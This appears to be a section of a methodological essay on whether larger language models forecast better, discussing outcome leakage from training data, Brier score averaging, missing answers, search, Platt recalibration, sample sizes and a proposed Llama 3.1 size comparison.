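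Remembering outcomes from training can hide inverse scaling. Suppose that without this memory a small model would have a Brier score of 0.20 and a large one 0.24, where lower is better. If memory moves both models' forecasts 30% of the way to the outcome on every question, they score 0.098 and 0.118, and the gap halves. But if the small model remembers less and its forecasts move only 10% of the way, it scores 0.162, and the large model looks clearly better.

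To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one Qwen model on news-style documents about real forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, more than GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini. With 64 documents per question, the improvement was 0.063 on average and 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions.

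Leakage can also change how real models rank. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) asked models 120 questions without letting them search. GPT-5.4 got 69.2% right, the most of the six models in the main comparison. When the researchers removed the questions that had opened before each model's cutoff, GPT-5.4 dropped to 52.7%, the lowest of the six. The second ranking isn't quite fair either, because it scores the models on different questions.

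Two of the six, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash, have the same cutoff, so the same questions were kept for both. Pro, which is presumably the larger, got six more questions right than Flash, and five of those six came from the 52 questions that had opened before the cutoff. This pattern would fit the larger model remembering more, but the numbers are tiny, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash didn't show it.

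Larger models don't always memorize more. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) measured memorization in five models used for stock-trading backtests. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had memorized the least, while Qwen2.5 14B and a DeepSeek model half its size were among those that had memorized the most.

The Llama 3.1 results in *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) contradict the paper's claim that standard models get worse with size once they trade outside their training period. The 70B version beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 19 percentage points in a period inside its training data and by 4 points in a later one. The 8B version beat it by 14 points in the first period and trailed it by 3 in the second. The larger model therefore did better in both periods, and its performance relative to buy-and-hold fell slightly less. The claim is based mainly on a DeepSeek model, which is from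 a different family, and the test covers only five stocks.

### Telling a model to forget doesn't work

Some researchers try to avoid leakage by telling the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. The models scored much better on the older questions, and telling them to ignore everything after 2022 removed only 48% of that advantage. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the older ones weren't much easier.

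Models trained to reason at length kept more of the advantage than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned anything from after the date. The study doesn't compare sizes, but it shows how leakage can change a ranking. On questions from after both models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1 scored about 0.21 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 0.23. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136.

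A model's forecasts can be worse for later events even without leakage, because its training data is more informative about the weeks just after its cutoff than about events a year later. This makes the usual check for leakage, which is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Relative to the human crowd, four of them still did significantly better on the earlier half of those questions, by up to 0.061.

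Zhang and Stadie test for leakage by comparing a model with a reference, such as a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. They found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 but no significant leakage in the other leading models. Their method can reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so it could miss leakage as large as the typical gap in score between larger and smaller models.

A model can sometimes infer the answers in a backtest without having memorized them. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If this question has already resolved, the answer must be Yes, because a No could not be confirmed until 2036. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions used in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* had resolved early. A more capable model is probably more likely to notice such clues, which would make it look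 like a better forecaster than it is.

They also found that stated cutoffs are unreliable and recommend leaving a gap of a few months after them. The Polymarket study had no such gap, and its "post-cutoff" questions began before some of its models' cutoffs. Using questions that have not yet resolved avoids all of these problems.

### An average score mostly reflects the near-even questions

Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster knows exactly which rare events will happen but nothing about the coin flips. Another knows nothing special about the rare events but does moderately well on the coin flips:

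| Forecaster | 50 coin-flip questions | 50 rare-event questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Forecasting every rare event perfectly improves the average score by only 0.024, about half as much as moderate skill on the coin flips. The average score therefore understates any difference between larger and smaller models on rare events, whichever forecasts them better.

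Suppose half the questions are about events with a 5% chance and half are coin flips. A large model gives every 5% event a 15% chance, while a small one gives it 5%. The large model scores 0.01 worse on those questions, which makes its overall average 0.005 worse. If it also scores 0.02 better on the coin flips, its overall average ends up 0.005 better than the small model's. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that forecasting improves with size and miss that the large model overestimates the chance of every rare event.

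An uneven mix of topics can also distort the average. In Paleka and colleagues' breakdown of ForecastBench's question bank, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts. An average over the whole bank would be weak evidence of whether size helps with politics or technology.

Wrongly recorded outcomes make good forecasters look worse than they are. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when software resolves questions. If 3% of outcomes are wrong, a model that is certain and always right gets a Brier score of 0.03 instead of 0, while a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25 either way. If the larger model is the better forecaster, these errors shrink its measured lead.

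### Getting a probability out of the model

Small models fail to give a usable answer more often than large ones, as many did in FOReCAst, and studies handle these failures differently. Li, Wang and colleagues left out malformed answers, but there were only a few per model. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) didn't ask again when a model refused. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems that can search, gives every option the same probability when an answer is missing.

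The way a test handles missing answers can decide which model scores better. Suppose a small model answers 80 of 100 questions and scores 0.18 on them, while a large model answers all 100 and scores 0.19 (lower is better). The small model is ahead if its missing answers are left out, but if they count as 50% forecasts, its score rises to 0.194 and it falls behind. The fairest comparison uses only the 80 questions that both models answered. If the other 20 were hard, the large model might have scored 0.17 on the 80 and 0.27 on the 20, which would put it ahead on the shared questions. Dropping failed answers usually favors the model that fails more often, as long as it fails on harder questions.

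The number of answers collected per question also matters. If a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single answer scores worse than the model's average answer by 0.10² = 0.01. Averaging five answers reduces the gap to 0.002. Averaging therefore helps the less consistent model more, whichever size it is. Li, Wang and colleagues averaged three answers per question, while *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used one.

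Researchers can also calculate a forecast from the model's next-word probabilities instead of asking it for a number. If the model assigns a 30% chance to "Yes" and 10% to "No", the forecast is 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%. Zhang and Stadie used this approach for their trained copies.

The two methods can rank model sizes differently, as they did with the Qwen3 models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' exam test. A size effect that appears with only one method may come from how the model expresses its forecasts.

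### Search can widen or narrow the gap

A larger model might search better, which would widen its lead. But search might also give a small model the facts it lacks, which would narrow it. *WORLDREASONER* varies both search and model tier. These are its Brier scores for two pairs, after removing questions that opened before the models' cutoffs:

| Model | No search | Search limited to earlier articles | Live web |
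|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.244 | 0.203 | 0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.210 | 0.183 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.244 | 0.146 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.271 | 0.200 | 0.028 |

With limited search, Gemini Pro's lead over Gemini Flash shrank from 0.034 to 0.020. DeepSeek Pro already trailed DeepSeek Flash, and the gap grew from 0.027 to 0.054. That gap is surprisingly large when both models score below 0.25, and the larger model's deficit goes against most same-family comparisons.

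The DeepSeek result could also easily change, because the models answered at most 68 questions and, with search, Pro got only four fewer right than Flash. If their scores vary about as much as those of the Qwen pair in the Polymarket study, the margin of error is roughly 0.05 either way. The scores also include some multiple-choice questions.

The two DeepSeek models were practically tied when they searched the live web, but the questions had resolved by then, so the models could often look up the answer. A test can also hide the effect of size by giving models too little information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, the best model without search scored only 55.0 on the Brier Index. A constant forecast scores 50, so there was little room for a difference between sizes. That benchmark would suit a comparison of sizes well because it runs every model with no search,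 with each of two kinds of limited search, and with both kinds together.

*Forecast-Dojo* found that search helped all 12 models it tested. Search improved GPT-5.5's Brier score from 0.698 to 0.564 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.805 to 0.655, so the gap between them shrank from 0.107 to 0.091. These scores seem to cover questions with several possible answers, which would explain why they are so high. The two models also come from different companies, so the comparison can at most show an effect of capability, not size.

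Search can bring leakage back. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the first result had the wrong date and revealed later events. A model that searches more skillfully may find more of these pages. Giving every model the same articles, as Bosse and colleagues did, prevents this, but the test then doesn't measure any real advantage a model has in searching.

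### What recalibration can reveal

If a larger model scores worse, recalibration can help show why. The most common method, Platt scaling, adjusts a model's probabilities using its record on earlier questions. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

Suppose a model is overconfident, and its record gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. The correction then halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A forecast of 99% becomes about 91%, and 50% stays at 50%. If the events the model rated at 90% happened 75% of the time, the correction removes a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225 on those forecasts.

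The other number, b, corrects a lean towards Yes or No. Setting b = −0.405 also divides the odds by 1.5, so the 75% becomes 67% and a forecast of 50% becomes 40%.

Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved its tournament bots' Brier scores on binary questions by an average of 0.016. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than that, 0.014, in Bosse and colleagues' test, so recalibrating only one of two models could easily reverse their order. In a 2024 test by the Center for AI Safety, Platt scaling improved the center's forecasting system from 0.0999 to 0.0934, which moved it ahead of the human crowd. The crowd scored 0.0952 without rescaling.

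When a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of a model's forecasts and keeps events with different forecasts in different groups, so the discrimination term in Murphy's split stays the same. If a large model's deficit disappears after both models have been recalibrated, the deficit was in calibration. Calibration accounted for nearly all of the larger model's deficit when two Llama 3.1 models predicted online debates.

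A deficit that remains after Platt scaling may lie in discrimination, but it may also be miscalibration that Platt scaling can't fix, because the method has only two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any rising curve. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tried both methods on forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, using only outcomes that were known before each forecast. The results were almost the same, 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling.

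### How many questions are enough?

Most comparisons of sizes use too few questions to detect a small gap. For two models that answer the same questions, the number needed for an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = (2.8 × s / gap)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a question. If s is 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,760 questions. With 100 questions, the gap has to be about 0.04. A test that small will usually miss a real difference between sizes, and the differences it does find will tend to be exaggerated.

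The assumed value of 0.15 is reasonable for similar models. The intervals from the Polymarket study imply about 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and about 0.21 for the two Qwen2.5 models. A value of 0.21 would raise the requirement to around 3,400 questions.

These numbers also apply only if the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups of five, with each group about one event, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, a test needs 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as many questions.

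When most questions depend on one event, adding more questions does little to reduce the effect of luck. Paleka and colleagues use the example of an election in which each party has a 50% chance and every question resolves Yes if the first party wins. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 50% scores 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the first party wins and 0.81 if it loses, for an average of 0.41. The overconfident forecaster therefore scores better half the time, even with 10,000 questions. An overconfident large model could beat a small one by luck in one test and lose badly in the next, so a comparison should cover several separate periods.

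### A test that would isolate size

Existing models allow a better test. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all with a cutoff of December 2023. Researchers could test the base models as well as the instruct models, in case Meta's post-training differed between sizes. They could read the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", which would give a forecast from every version on every question. They could also ask the instruct models to state a percentage, to show what a user would see.

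The questions should be unresolved when the models answer. The models' knowledge is almost three years old, so each would need the same short set of recent articles, with no market prices or crowd forecasts to copy. A second run in which each model does its own searching would show how much of any gap between larger and smaller models comes from how well they find information.

The thresholds should reach far above the usual outcomes. For example, researchers could ask whether the number of measles cases in a state will exceed its current level, twice that level and ten times that level. They would have to choose which quantities to ask about without knowing whether those quantities will keep growing, and report the scores for each threshold separately.

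The extreme thresholds may need surprisingly few questions. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, the small model forecasts 1% and the large model forecasts 10%. The large model scores about 0.008 worse on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is only about 0.018, so a few hundred independent questions would be enough to detect the gap. The ordinary thresholds need more, and a few thousand separate quantities would be a sensible target.

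Tiwari and colleagues did something close to this. They gave 4,974 binary questions to gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion, without giving them search or the market's forecast. They required each model's cutoff to be at least 31 days before the forecast date, and their intervals account for some questions being about the same event. But the questions had already resolved, the two Llama models are different versions, and the study aimed to find out when a model can improve an existing forecast, not whether larger models forecast better. Running the two gpt-oss models on several thousand open questions would be a first step that takes little compute.
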